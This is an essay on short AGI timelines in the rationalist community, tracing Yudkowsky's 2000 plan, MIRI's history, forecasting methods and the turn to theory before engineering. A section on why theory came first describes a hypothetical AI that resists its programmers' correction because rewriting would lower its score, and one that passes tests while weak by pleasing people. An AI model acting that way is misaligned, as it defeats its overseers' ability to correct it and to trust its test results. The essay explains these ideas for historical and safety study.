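# Short AGI timelines in the rationalist community, and the choice of theory before engineering

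## What a timeline is, and who held these beliefs

The rationalist community is a loose movement that formed online around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and essayist. Many of its members thought it seriously possible that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, would arrive within their lifetimes and would endanger everyone if its makers got its goals wrong. Some also held that researchers should work out a mathematical theory of such a machine before anyone built one. These two beliefs seem to conflict, since people who expect AGI soon would have the least time to develop a theory first. How far the first belief shaped the second is an open question.

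### The community and its institute

The earliest meeting places were mailing lists. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about greater-than-human intelligence, opened in March 1999 under Yudkowsky's control. SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", followed in February 2000, and its members discussed superintelligent machines and threats to human survival. In November 2006, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, a new group blog on human reasoning. Yudkowsky's posts there became the starting material for LessWrong, a community blog that opened in February 2009. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky was making less progress on AI safety than he wanted, so he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required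 in order to find and train other researchers.

The community's institute is older than either blog. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky has been its best-known thinker from the start. Luke Muehlhauser was its executive director from 2011 to 2015. During his tenure, in early 2013, the institute decided to focus more exclusively on technical research, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. Nate Soares succeeded him as director and became MIRI's president in 2023.

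One of the institute's recurring ideas is Friendly AI, its early name for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humanity. The hard part is keeping the goals good, because the AI has to preserve them each time it rewrites itself.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. The *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) treated "the Friendly AI problem" as the old term for alignment, but "alignment" is broader, since researchers now also use it for systems that do not improve themselves.

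A hard takeoff is an AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days to months, too fast for anyone else to catch up. The idea rests on I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which a sufficiently advanced machine builds a smarter version of itself, which then builds an even smarter one. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky considered the key issue to be the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. The process keeps accelerating if each gain makes the next one easier, but may peter out if gains get progressively harder.

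The speed of takeoff is separate from the date of AGI. A person can expect AGI in fifty years and a hard takeoff the week after. But anyone who expects a hard takeoff has to treat the arrival of AGI as a deadline, because there would be no time afterwards to study the machine and correct the theory.

### AGI and the dates people give for it

A forecast of AGI is only as clear as the forecaster's idea of AGI. In MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), Muehlhauser described general intelligence as a capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning roughly the ability to reach goals in many kinds of environment without vast resources. He then listed four tests, in what he took to be rising order of difficulty:

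- a program fools half the judges in a thirty-minute conversation that includes sound and images;
- a robot walks into an unfamiliar American house and works out how to make coffee;
- a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree;
- machines become able to do economically important jobs, a test that Muehlhauser took from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson.

Muehlhauser leaned towards the last, and expected to replace it with a better definition within twenty years. He had reason to be tentative, since earlier researchers had misjudged what chess would show. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues had written that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellect. By 2013 machines had been beating the best human players for about fifteen years, and AGI still seemed to Muehlhauser "several decades away". The problem of defining AGI remained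 after his time as director. *A Definition of AGI*, a paper with contributors from some thirty institutions, opens with the claim that the lack of a concrete definition hides the gap between specialised AI and human-level cognition. Two people who give different dates for AGI may therefore expect the same technical progress and differ only in how they define the term.

A timeline, in this literature, is a person's probability distribution over the date when AGI arrives. People usually report only the median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, which leaves out how uncertain they are. Suppose Ann and Bob both have a median of twenty years, but Ann is fairly sure of her estimate and Bob is not. A convenient formula for the chance that AGI arrives within *t* years is Φ(ln(*t*/*m*)/σ), where *m* is the median, σ measures how spread out the person's beliefs are,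 and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. With σ at 0.5 for Ann and 1.5 for Bob, the formula gives the following probabilities.

| Chance that AGI arrives within | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (narrow) | 8% | 50% | 97% |
| Bob (broad) | 32% | 50% | 73% |

Bob assigns about four times as much probability as Ann to the next ten years, and about eight times as much to a wait of more than fifty years. He therefore has more reason than she does both to prepare for an emergency and to start a project that will take half a century. A historian who knew only that both had said "twenty years" would miss these differences.

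Real forecasts look more like Bob's. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, is among the best-known proponents of short timelines. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examined Kokotajlo's distribution for when an AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such an AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own median, for AI that transforms the world, was 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years. He concluded that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones.

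Comparing different kinds of summary numbers can make a forecaster seem to have changed their mind. Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied for him and his co-forecaster Eli Lifland that the reporters had compared the group's old modal year, the most likely year, with a different kind of figure from a newer model. Kokotajlo's median had in fact moved later, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026.

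### How soon counts as short

A short timeline puts much of its probability on an early date, but what people counted as early has changed considerably. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) worked towards a date ten years away, though he called it "not the most likely date". In a 2013 public discussion of MIRI's strategy, Muehlhauser gave twenty years as an example of AGI coming surprisingly soon.

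That was close to ordinary usage. Helen Toner (2025), in *'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, recalled that before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, having short timelines meant thinking that advanced AI might come within one's lifetime, perhaps in as little as ten or twenty years. Opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next thirty years or so.

By its 2024 update, MIRI was using "soon" to mean that AGI might well be only a few years away and no longer seemed likely to take thirty years or more. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was nine years and the mean was 14.6. One researcher's forecast of 52 years accounts for part of the gap between the median and the mean, and shows that MIRI's researchers did not share a single timeline.

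The numbers for 2026 are smaller again. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that an AGI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. This is a lower bar than AGI, for which the group gives later dates. In August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier. The forecasts now explicitly assume, where earlier ones were unclear, that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A date forecast under that condition will tend to be earlier than an unconditional prediction, so the two should not go on one graph without a warning.

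A timeline has to include both the predicted year and the wait until then. Someone who said "twenty years" in 2013 and someone who says "seven years" in 2026 both predict AGI in 2033, but the first had time to train a generation of mathematicians, while the second may not have time to train one doctoral student and use the results.

Some of the most important figures decline to give a date. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they do not know how long it will take, and that it could be another ten years or a breakthrough could come tomorrow. They still want humanity to react soon. A real chance of an early date is enough for such urgency, which is another reason not to infer someone's median estimate from the tone of their warnings.

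### Theory, engineering and the direction of influence

One theoretical problem concerns an agent that takes an action only when it can prove, within some formal system of logic, that the action is safe. Before the agent hands over control to a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same logic, it must prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. This means proving "if P is provable, then P is true" for each statement P of the form "this action is safe".

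A theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents this. If a system of this kind proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. An agent that secured the guarantee for every action could therefore prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones, which would make its proofs worthless. An agent with sound logic cannot give that blanket approval to a successor whose logic is as strong as its own. MIRI (2013) cited this "Löbian obstacle" in its strategy for that year as a Friendly AI problem precise enough to count as mathematics.

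In engineering, by contrast, a team might train a neural network to refuse to help with building weapons. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts to fit examples. The team sends the network several thousand test requests, counts the failures, changes the training and tries again. The failure rate describes only that network's response to those requests, so the team may learn little from it about a much more capable network next year. The theorem covers every agent that meets its assumptions, including agents that nobody can yet build, though it is uncertain whether any real machine will meet them.

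There are respectable arguments both for and against prioritising theory when timelines are short. Ord lists foundational research, along with founding new fields and completing a PhD, among the projects that pay off only after a number of years. Quicker options beat most of these projects over the next three years, but the projects become more worthwhile the longer the wait for AGI. By this reasoning, long timelines favour theory, while short ones favour work that engineers can test on existing systems. Toner describes an older argument for the opposite conclusion. If AGI might be only ten or twenty years off and preparation could take decades, the slow work has to start at once. A short timeline is then a reason to begin theory, provided it leaves enough time to finish.

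Timelines may also have mattered less than either argument implies. A researcher who believes that no amount of testing can make a self-improving machine safe will want a theory first whether AGI is ten years away or eighty. The choice of plan can also influence the timeline, since people committed to a plan have a motive to believe in the date that suits it.

The evidence for choosing among these possibilities consists of statements people made at the time, their later recollections, and inferences by others. The AI Futures Project's history of its own forecasts contains all three. Kokotajlo wrote in February 2025 that his median had moved to 2028, and the statement survives. Lifland's median was 2038 in January 2024, twelve years earlier than his 2022 median, but he now says he forgets exactly why he changed it and offers only a probable explanation. Nobody recorded a median for Kokotajlo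 in 2018, so the history's "2070" is a guess based on the 30% chance he had given to human-level machine intelligence by 2040. Both men are writing about themselves a few years later, and they were unusually careful to publish their numbers. Records of anyone's probabilities from the institute's early years are likely to be poorer.

Statements from the time are the best guide to what people were willing to argue in public, though many were also appeals for recruits or donations. Later recollections can supply motives that nobody wrote down, but they tend to make the order of events neater than it was. According to MIRI's 2024 account, the founders were at first trying to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they believed greater intelligence brings greater morality, and they turned to alignment only around 2003. Yet the institute's stated purpose for 2000 to 2006, which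 Timelines Wiki quotes from its tax forms, was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. The founders may have meant something different by "Friendly" in 2000 than they did later, so the two accounts may be compatible, but a clean break around 2003 looks doubtful.

Inference is the weakest of the three and the hardest to avoid, because people rarely write "I chose this project because of my timeline". A group may have expected AGI soon and also done mathematics without the first leading to the second. The case is stronger if the group changed its forecast before it changed its research, and stronger still if someone involved connected the two at the time. It is weaker if the same people gave other reasons for their choice that would have applied whenever they expected AGI.

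## 1999 to 2002: a target date of 2010 and a plan to build the first AGI

On New Year's Day 2000, Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity* on a mailing list. It was his scheme for creating a smarter-than-human intelligence, an event he called the Singularity. He planned to do this by building a seed AI, a program that starts out less able than a person and improves its own design until it surpasses people. The announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), gave the target date as 2010, "assuming we get started soon". Yudkowsky was twenty, and the institute did not exist yet.

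### A deadline set by nanotechnology

Yudkowsky chose 2010 as the target because of nanotechnology, the expected ability to build materials and machines atom by atom. He thought that powerful organisations would race to turn it into weapons and would use them at once for blackmail or attack. He believed these weapons would lack the built-in limits that made nuclear war unlikely. He thought most of the world's population would probably die, with a significant chance that nobody would survive. He admitted that he found it hard to picture how the world would descend into war, and that he could find no account of what nanotechnology would be able to do at each stage or how long its software would take to develop. But he thought a superhuman AI could prevent the catastrophe if it was built first.

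To see which technologies could still affect the outcome, he gave each a "CRNS" ("Current Rate No Singularity") date, the year it would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and nobody intervened. He had given nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2012, but moved that to 2010 or earlier after recent breakthroughs and investments. Uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, had a date of 2040, and he thought it too far behind and too hard to speed up. AI's date was 2020, only ten years behind nanotechnology, and he considered it easy to invest in. The task was therefore to bring AI forward by ten years, or by fifteen to be safer, which is why he preferred 2005.

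This deadline changed with news about nanotechnology, whereas a forecast of AI should change with news about AI. If a laboratory had learned to assemble molecules in 2000, Yudkowsky would have needed his AI sooner, even though AI would have been no closer.

He also did not need to think success was likely. His method was to multiply the value of each possible future by its probability and choose the action with the highest total. In his example, one action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30% and to the Singularity with 50%, while another leads to war with 20% and to the Singularity with 45%. Suppose the Singularity is worth *s*, war is worth −*w*, and every other outcome is worth nothing. The first action is then worth 0.5*s* − 0.3*w* and the second 0.45*s* − 0.2*w*, so the second is better whenever *w* is more than half of *s*. An action's value depends on how far it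 shifts the probabilities, so a project that will probably miss its deadline can still be the best one available.

Yudkowsky planned to continue even if the project missed its deadline and nanotechnology came first. In that case, he wanted survival stations in space and a seed AI designed in advance that would be far too inefficient for existing computers but could run by brute force on those built with nanotechnology. He considered the advance design the most effective precaution.

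Readers later took the target for a prediction, and at least one list of predicted Singularity dates put Yudkowsky under 2005. He had protested that he had a "target date" and did not "project" one. But he had helped blur the difference, because by early 2001 he was giving nearly the same years as his expectation.

### An industry to build one mind

Yudkowsky wanted to spread the work over the whole computer industry because he held that a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget. A team working alone would use up its resources on a few simple algorithms and the tools to write them. Reaching the goal by 2010 would also require growth as fast as the Web's, which a private effort probably could not achieve. The core of the AI, which he called Aicore, would be open-source, so anyone could read, use and improve its code. Volunteers would test and debug it, and companies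 would extend it because doing so was profitable.

Yudkowsky planned modest first products, modelled on Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that improved its own rules of thumb and had produced original results in game-playing and chip design. Aicore would first match Eurisko and then help programmers find bugs. He argued that companies would pay for anything that made software cheaper to write, because information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States. The tool would also need to understand other people's code, which is a step towards a program that understands its own.

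Yudkowsky's schedule, which he called a set of wild guesses, began with a new programming language that volunteers could start work on within six to twelve months. A first AI that did something impressive would take two or three years, and gaining a substantial number of users would take at least four. That left six years for the rest of the work. He conceded that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". He estimated that the project would cost around $100,000 to start and would need $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. The money would pay for one developer to work on the language and for Yudkowsky to work on the AI. The two of them were meant to start an industry, and he did not expect them to reach the Singularity without it.

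A ten-year deadline led Yudkowsky to begin engineering almost at once, with little time scheduled for theory. He allowed himself a month or two to think through the basic concepts of the AI and another month or two to settle its architecture, after which he would write a prototype and probably redesign it.

### From an industry to a small cluster

The plan lasted about eight months. According to Timelines Wiki, large parts of it were labelled "obsolete" from 1 September 2000, five weeks after the institute's founding. In a note at the head of the surviving copy, last modified in April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute did not plan to use an open-source method. A private research team would design the seed AI in three stages, with the industry as a fallback. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which might make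 it possible to build one with fewer resources. He set out this understanding in the second version of his design paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*.

In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a member of the Extropians mailing list, wrote that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity had moved from 2035, as he remembered it, to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, replied on 17 January with four reasons for the change.

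The main one was that he now thought he knew how to build the AI himself on a Beowulf network, a group of ordinary computers wired together to work as one, which a small charity could own. This was the last of several reductions in the hardware he planned to use. In October 1999, *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had described his "hoped-for timeline", in which the institute would borrow all the spare computing power on the planet for a day. The AI would start on 8 January 2008, begin rewriting itself wholesale at nine in the morning, and complete the Singularity by two in the afternoon. By January 2000 he had given up on using the Internet, mainly because such a public experiment would invite regulation and protest, and was thinking of renting a supercomputer for a few days.

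If he was right, the schedule no longer needed four years for seeding an industry, or time for humanity to pool its programming skill. Nor did the project need thousands of outside contributors, since the original plan included them only because it assumed that no single group could design a mind.

His second reason was a lower estimate of the computing power that human-level intelligence requires. A brain cell fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor running at a billion cycles a second completes five million steps in the time a cell takes for one. Yudkowsky argued that the brain uses its enormous number of cells mainly to do at once, in a single slow step, work that a fast machine could do one operation after another. Running a spreadsheet on processors limited to 200 cycles a second would also take a vast number of them working in parallel, but because the processors are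 slow, not because spreadsheets need that many. He therefore cut his estimate by "three or four orders of magnitude", or a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

Yudkowsky did not publish the arithmetic, but the effect on the date is easy to work out. His hardware estimate fell from 10^17 operations a second, which he had associated with 2025, to between 10^13 and 10^14. If affordable computing power doubles every eighteen months, a 1,000-fold reduction (ten doublings) makes the date fifteen years earlier, and a 10,000-fold reduction (a little over thirteen) makes it twenty years earlier, so the hardware would be ready between 2005 and 2010. If the doubling takes two years, the hardware would be ready twenty to 27 years earlier, and the earliest date falls before he wrote the message. Either way, hardware was no longer much of an obstacle, and the date depended almost entirely on whether he knew how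 to design the software.

Cutting the estimate also made the small cluster believable, since no charity could have afforded a machine that ran 10^17 operations a second. But the argument works only if most of the brain's parallel activity makes up for the slowness of its cells. If the cells are mostly doing different useful things at the same time, a fast processor saves much less.

Third, nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, as had cognitive science and commercial AI to a lesser extent. He gave faster nanotechnology here as a reason to expect the Singularity sooner, whereas in the original plan it was a reason to need AI sooner.

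The last reason was that Yudkowsky had changed the question. He used to ask how ludicrous it was to imagine ever drawing a state pension, and now he asked when he would have to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2005 and a 90% chance by 2020 would answer the first question with a date near 2020 and the second with one near 2005, without having changed their mind. So part of the apparent move from 2025 to 2008 came from switching from one end of the distribution to the other. But his estimate had also moved earlier. He wrote that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity", though his range still ran to 2020.

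The institute also made forecasts. In 2001, its published best guess was that its final-stage AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". In the plan of January 2000, 2005 had been the preferred target, 2010 the main target, and 2020 the date for AI if nobody intervened. The match may be partly coincidence, but the institute now thought it would succeed in years that were first chosen because they would come before nanotechnology.

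Samantha Atkins challenged this on the mailing list, asking where the design, the staffing plan and the funding were, and whether anyone had reviewed the argument about the brain. Yudkowsky replied the next day that he had claimed only to think he knew how to do it, not to have written it down. On peer review, he said he had to choose the best argument he could find and make his best guess from it, whether or not others had checked it. He said the institute still needed tax-exempt status, a design detailed enough for engineers to start on, money, and the engineers themselves. By Timelines Wiki's dates, it had the tax exemption within three months. The other items were much harder, and the forecast of 2008 depended on all of them.

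### Flare and the milestones

The institute kept the programming language from its original plan when it changed strategy. In July 2001 it launched Flare, with a programmer named Dmitriy Myshkin in charge. KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001) quoted Yudkowsky as calling the existing tools for AI inadequate. According to *PROJ: Flare* (2001), an announcement to the Extropians list, the language was still to be open-source, so the institute kept its plan to use volunteers on the tools after dropping that plan for the AI itself.

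Flare was supposed to make it easy for a program to examine and change itself. In LISP, an older language much used in AI, programs and data are both written as lists, and an item's meaning often depends on its place in the list. Inserting a note can therefore move other items and change their meaning. Flare used XML, a format in which every item has a name, so a note can go almost anywhere without affecting the meaning of the items around it.

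The Singularity Institute wanted its programming language, Flare, to let an AI tinker with code, guided by a programmer's declarations and tests. *Goals of Flare* (2001) described this as strictly a task for AI. For example, a programmer might declare that a function for adding up a bill alters nothing else in the program, and attach a set of tests. An AI could then rewrite the function, run it, see whether it had broken the declaration, and use the tests to compare the new version with the old.

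The foreword to the Flare document, titled "Earth needs Flare", promised solutions to problems that programmers could not realistically solve in any other language. The document later said that nine-tenths or even 97% of self-improving AI was cognitive science and had very little to do with languages. Atkins (2001) disliked the basic idea. She objected in *Re: PROJ: Flare* that XML was a format for moving data between systems, and she could hardly think of "a more crippled way" to write something so sophisticated. The project ended in 2003.

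On 5 August 2001, *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky 2001) set out a separate list of goals for developing the AI itself. The first was to get the parts to work in isolation. Next, all the parts together would produce a single "choreographed" thought, which the programmers had planned in advance but which ran on general machinery. Three parallel tracks would follow, for forming concepts, combining them into thoughts, and letting one thought trigger the next.

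The concept track shows how much work remained. The programmers would first write the concept "three billiard balls" by hand. Later they would delete it and put the AI in a simulated world where the concept was obvious and useful, to see whether the AI formed it again on its own. Yudkowsky wrote that getting it to form the concept "number" this way would be "extremely difficult". He guessed that the AI could learn noughts and crosses somewhere in the middle of the track.

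All this belonged to the first of three stages, which ended in general intelligence. In the second, the AI would use that intelligence to understand its own design and rewrite itself in machine code, the instructions a processor carries out directly. In the third, people would mostly teach it, until its skills reached human level and the Singularity followed. The milestones had no dates, so no one could have used them to check whether the institute was on course for 2008.

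Yudkowsky included safety in the sequence. The structures meant to keep the AI's goals good had to be complete before the AI moved into machine code or became creative in modelling itself, and he thought programmers could build most of them into a fairly early system. He warned that a hard takeoff might come sooner than planned, because he knew of many steps that should be sufficient for one but did not know which were necessary. He took this as a reason to add the safety features early, and only later as a reason to stop building until he had a theory.

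### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, used these early forecasts to argue that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk no more weight than those of anyone else who was clever and had thought about it for a long time. His two clearest examples were Yudkowsky's beliefs that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default, and that a small team had a substantial chance of building AGI before 2010. Garfinkel also cited the claims for Flare as a sign that Yudkowsky overrated his own insights. Garfinkel described the examples as cherry-picked, and thought there was about a 50% chance he would end up wanting to correct something in the post.

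The original plan's 2010 date was a deadline that Yudkowsky never called likely, so missing it does not count as a failed forecast. The institute's best guess of 2001 was a forecast, however, and the nanotechnology date, on which everything else was based, had been one from the start. Yudkowsky had given a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020 if nobody intervened. Nobody intervened, and machines that build things atom by atom in the way he feared had not appeared by 2020.

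Yudkowsky's defenders pointed to his age, and one compared the exercise to digging up someone's old school essays. Garfinkel had already raised this point and answered that twenty is not that young and that Yudkowsky had by then thought about the subject a great deal. Yudkowsky later said in his own defence that almost nobody put probability distributions on such forecasts in 1999. Yet the plan he published on the first day of 2000 contains a probability distribution for nanotechnology and advises expressing beliefs in "curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties", so his mistake was in his estimates rather than his method.

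Another reply was that the institute had followed its best guess with a warning, which Garfinkel's quotation leaves out, that it was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky's estimates did depend on funding. He once said he would have a reasonable chance of reaching the Singularity by 2005 if someone gave him $100 million a year, about a thousand times the yearly budget in his original plan. Still, if the institute thought such money unlikely, it should have published a later date. The warning makes the forecast more modest, but it also makes the forecast hard to count as wrong.

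One commenter on the post argued instead that people who explore a new field will get some claims wrong, and that those with clean records have often claimed nothing important. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was an unusually innovative thinker, but said this was no reason to trust his probabilities. Garfinkel's argument is stronger for the dates of 2000 and 2001, which have not held up even though the worry about superhuman AI has lasted.

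Yudkowsky had also disowned the work, telling readers of his personal website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as written by a different person who happened to share his name. That covers the plan, the messages of January 2001 and the milestones. Garfinkel replied that this did not settle the matter, because when Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he mainly explained why he had taken so long to see how hard and how important it was to give an AI the right goals. Garfinkel had found nothing by Yudkowsky explaining why his dates had been wrong.

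## 2002 to 2008: why engineering was put off until there was a theory

Yudkowsky did explain at length his early mistake about morality. As a teenager he had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it, so its builders did not need to choose its goals. MIRI dates its turn away from this belief to around 2003.

### A change of mind in two steps

The fullest account is Yudkowsky's recollection in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). It places the turning point in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have been fatal. He remembered a single moment when he knew he had to stop and say "I'm not ready to write code". By 2001 he had already accepted that an AI's goals needed attention, but he had not really believed that humanity could fail. He compared himself to a teenager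 who knows that people die in car crashes but still doesn't wear a seat belt.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), written nearer the time, gives a longer chronology. In it, Yudkowsky dated his "huge philosophical blunder" about morality to the age of sixteen and wrote that he was twenty before he acknowledged the problem. He turned twenty in September 1999. That date fits the institute's founding purpose of building a "Friendly" AI, as well as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which described the design features that a benevolent AI would need.

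The change probably came in two steps, which MIRI's later account merges into one. Around 2000 he accepted that somebody had to design the goals, but he still planned to build the AI as soon as possible, with safety features included. In late 2002 he decided that nobody should build it before understanding why the goals would hold.

The halt also looks less abrupt in the records than he later remembered. On 7 November 2002, Yudkowsky told a mailing list in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (2002) that Brian and Sabine Atkins could no longer fund his position, which paid $24,000 a year and included free housing. He named two first steps already under way, building a movement and developing as much Friendly AI theory as possible "in advance". He did not mention stopping anything, though he may have written this a few weeks before the moment he later described.

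By May 2004 the pause was official policy. Tyler Emerson, the institute's new executive director, wrote in its new bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, that the institute would not begin a project with a major potential for existential risk until it had proof that the net result would be positive for all of humanity (Emerson 2004). He also reported that the design framework for the AI was "close to completion". Much work remained on the theory of Friendliness, but he thought the institute was close enough to start forming the development team, which had two confirmed members. The institute was treating theory as the last thing to finish before a software project, and nothing in the bulletin suggests that it expected the theory to take decades.

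The institute could hardly have afforded engineering anyway, so it gave up little by deciding not to program. The donations listed for March and April 2004 come to about $9,000, of which $7,000 came from one person, and the institute was trying to raise a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. But lack of money is a poor explanation for the policy. Yudkowsky recalled that people in the field gave some credit to anyone who was ready to write code and lacked only funding, and none to anyone who admitted not being ready, so the old line that he was ready would have been a better way to raise money.

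### Why a working design was not enough

The argument for theory first, pieced together from what Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 and 2008, has four steps.

1. Good goals do not come free with intelligence. An AI trained to make people smile might, once it was powerful enough, cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces. Greater intelligence makes it better at hitting its target and leaves the target where it was. This is true whether the takeoff is fast or slow.
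2. People may be unable to correct a self-improving AI once it is running, because it judges any proposed change by the goals it already has. This step needs a hard takeoff, or something close to one. If a machine stays weaker than its makers for years, they can switch it off and rebuild it even if its goals give it reason to resist.
3. The makers must therefore know beforehand why the AI will keep the goals they gave it, through every rewrite of its own code. This depends on a hard takeoff too, since makers who could fix the goals later would not need to know so much at the start.
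4. A design that merely seems to work is not enough. While an AI is weak, the easiest way for it to produce smiles may be to please people, so it will pass its tests. A gradual takeoff would weaken this step without removing it, because a flaw might show itself while it was still small enough to repair.

An AI would resist correction if it weighed outcomes by value and probability, as in Yudkowsky's plan of 2000. Suppose it scores outcomes by the number of smiling faces, and expects a trillion if left alone but only a thousand if its programmers rewrite it to care about happiness. Under its current scoring, being rewritten is a billion times worse than being left alone. This is true even if the AI understands perfectly well what the programmers want.

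An AI that rewrites itself many times is also unlikely to keep its goals unless each rewrite is almost certain to preserve them. If each rewrite has an independent 99% chance of leaving the goals intact, they have about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred rewrites and less than a 1% chance of surviving five hundred. Yudkowsky therefore wanted an AI that could establish by deduction, with a probability close to 100%, that each new version had the same goal. He counted directed evolution, in which programs change partly at random, among the easier ways to wipe out humanity. Even deduction was not sufficient, since an AI could faithfully preserve a goal that its programmers had misunderstood.

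None of the four steps includes a date. If anything, a near date was an argument against waiting for a theory, because careless projects might finish first while careful people were still thinking. Yudkowsky remembered making this argument himself. In 2008 he answered that he was "not being graded on a curve", because even the best of the competing projects could still kill everyone.

### What theory meant in 2004

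*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* divides Friendly AI into three problems. The first is to keep a precisely specified goal constant while the AI rewrites itself, which Yudkowsky thought "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". The second is to choose something good for the AI to do. The third and hardest is to design a framework for the goal that does not wipe out the human species by default. His ranking turned out to be optimistic, because nine years later MIRI was presenting the Löbian obstacle as an unsolved difficulty in the first problem.

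"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" is mostly about choosing something good for an AI to do. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out the volition of humanity as a whole and act on what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

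Three quantities would limit what the AI did with its answer. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is, "muddle" is how far it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. The AI would act only where people's wishes cohered. The strength and clarity of those wishes counted as well as the number of people who held them, so strong, clear opposition from 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference held by 60%. If the result was too chaotic, a young AI was supposed to call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

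Yudkowsky meant the procedure only as a starting point. The AI would use it to work out what sort of AI, if any, humanity wanted, and could then replace itself with the answer. The programmers therefore did not have to get every moral question right on the first attempt. He also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would approve or veto the predicted outcome.

This theory was a specification. Yudkowsky warned that he had described what he wanted but not how to do it, which would take "actual math". He revised part of the essay within two days of writing it, and thought he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He also thought arguments about the AI's eventual wishes were so distracting that he set fees for having them on the SL4 list, from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a pass lasting until the Singularity.

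In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, which uses the document's original name, Hibbard (2005) judged the document an improvement on the institute's earlier guidelines because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good" and "mistaken", but objected that it discounted politics before the Singularity. Yudkowsky thought the fight over who controls an AI should wait until somebody could build a safe one.

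Meanwhile, the institute was looking for programmers. According to Timelines Wiki, Yudkowsky wrote in April 2003 that it needed "extremely bright" ones, and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, a 2017 blog post, quotes passages from his advice to applicants, "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer", which it dates to 2003. For work that could be separated from the deep problems of AI, he mainly asked for programming ability, experience and reliable output, probably in Java. Some cognitive science would help. He was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", and admitted that he had written much of the page to scare people away. When the blogger asked him about the page in 2017, he did not retract it, but compared it to an old paper that a scientist would no longer write the same way.

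### A deadline without a date

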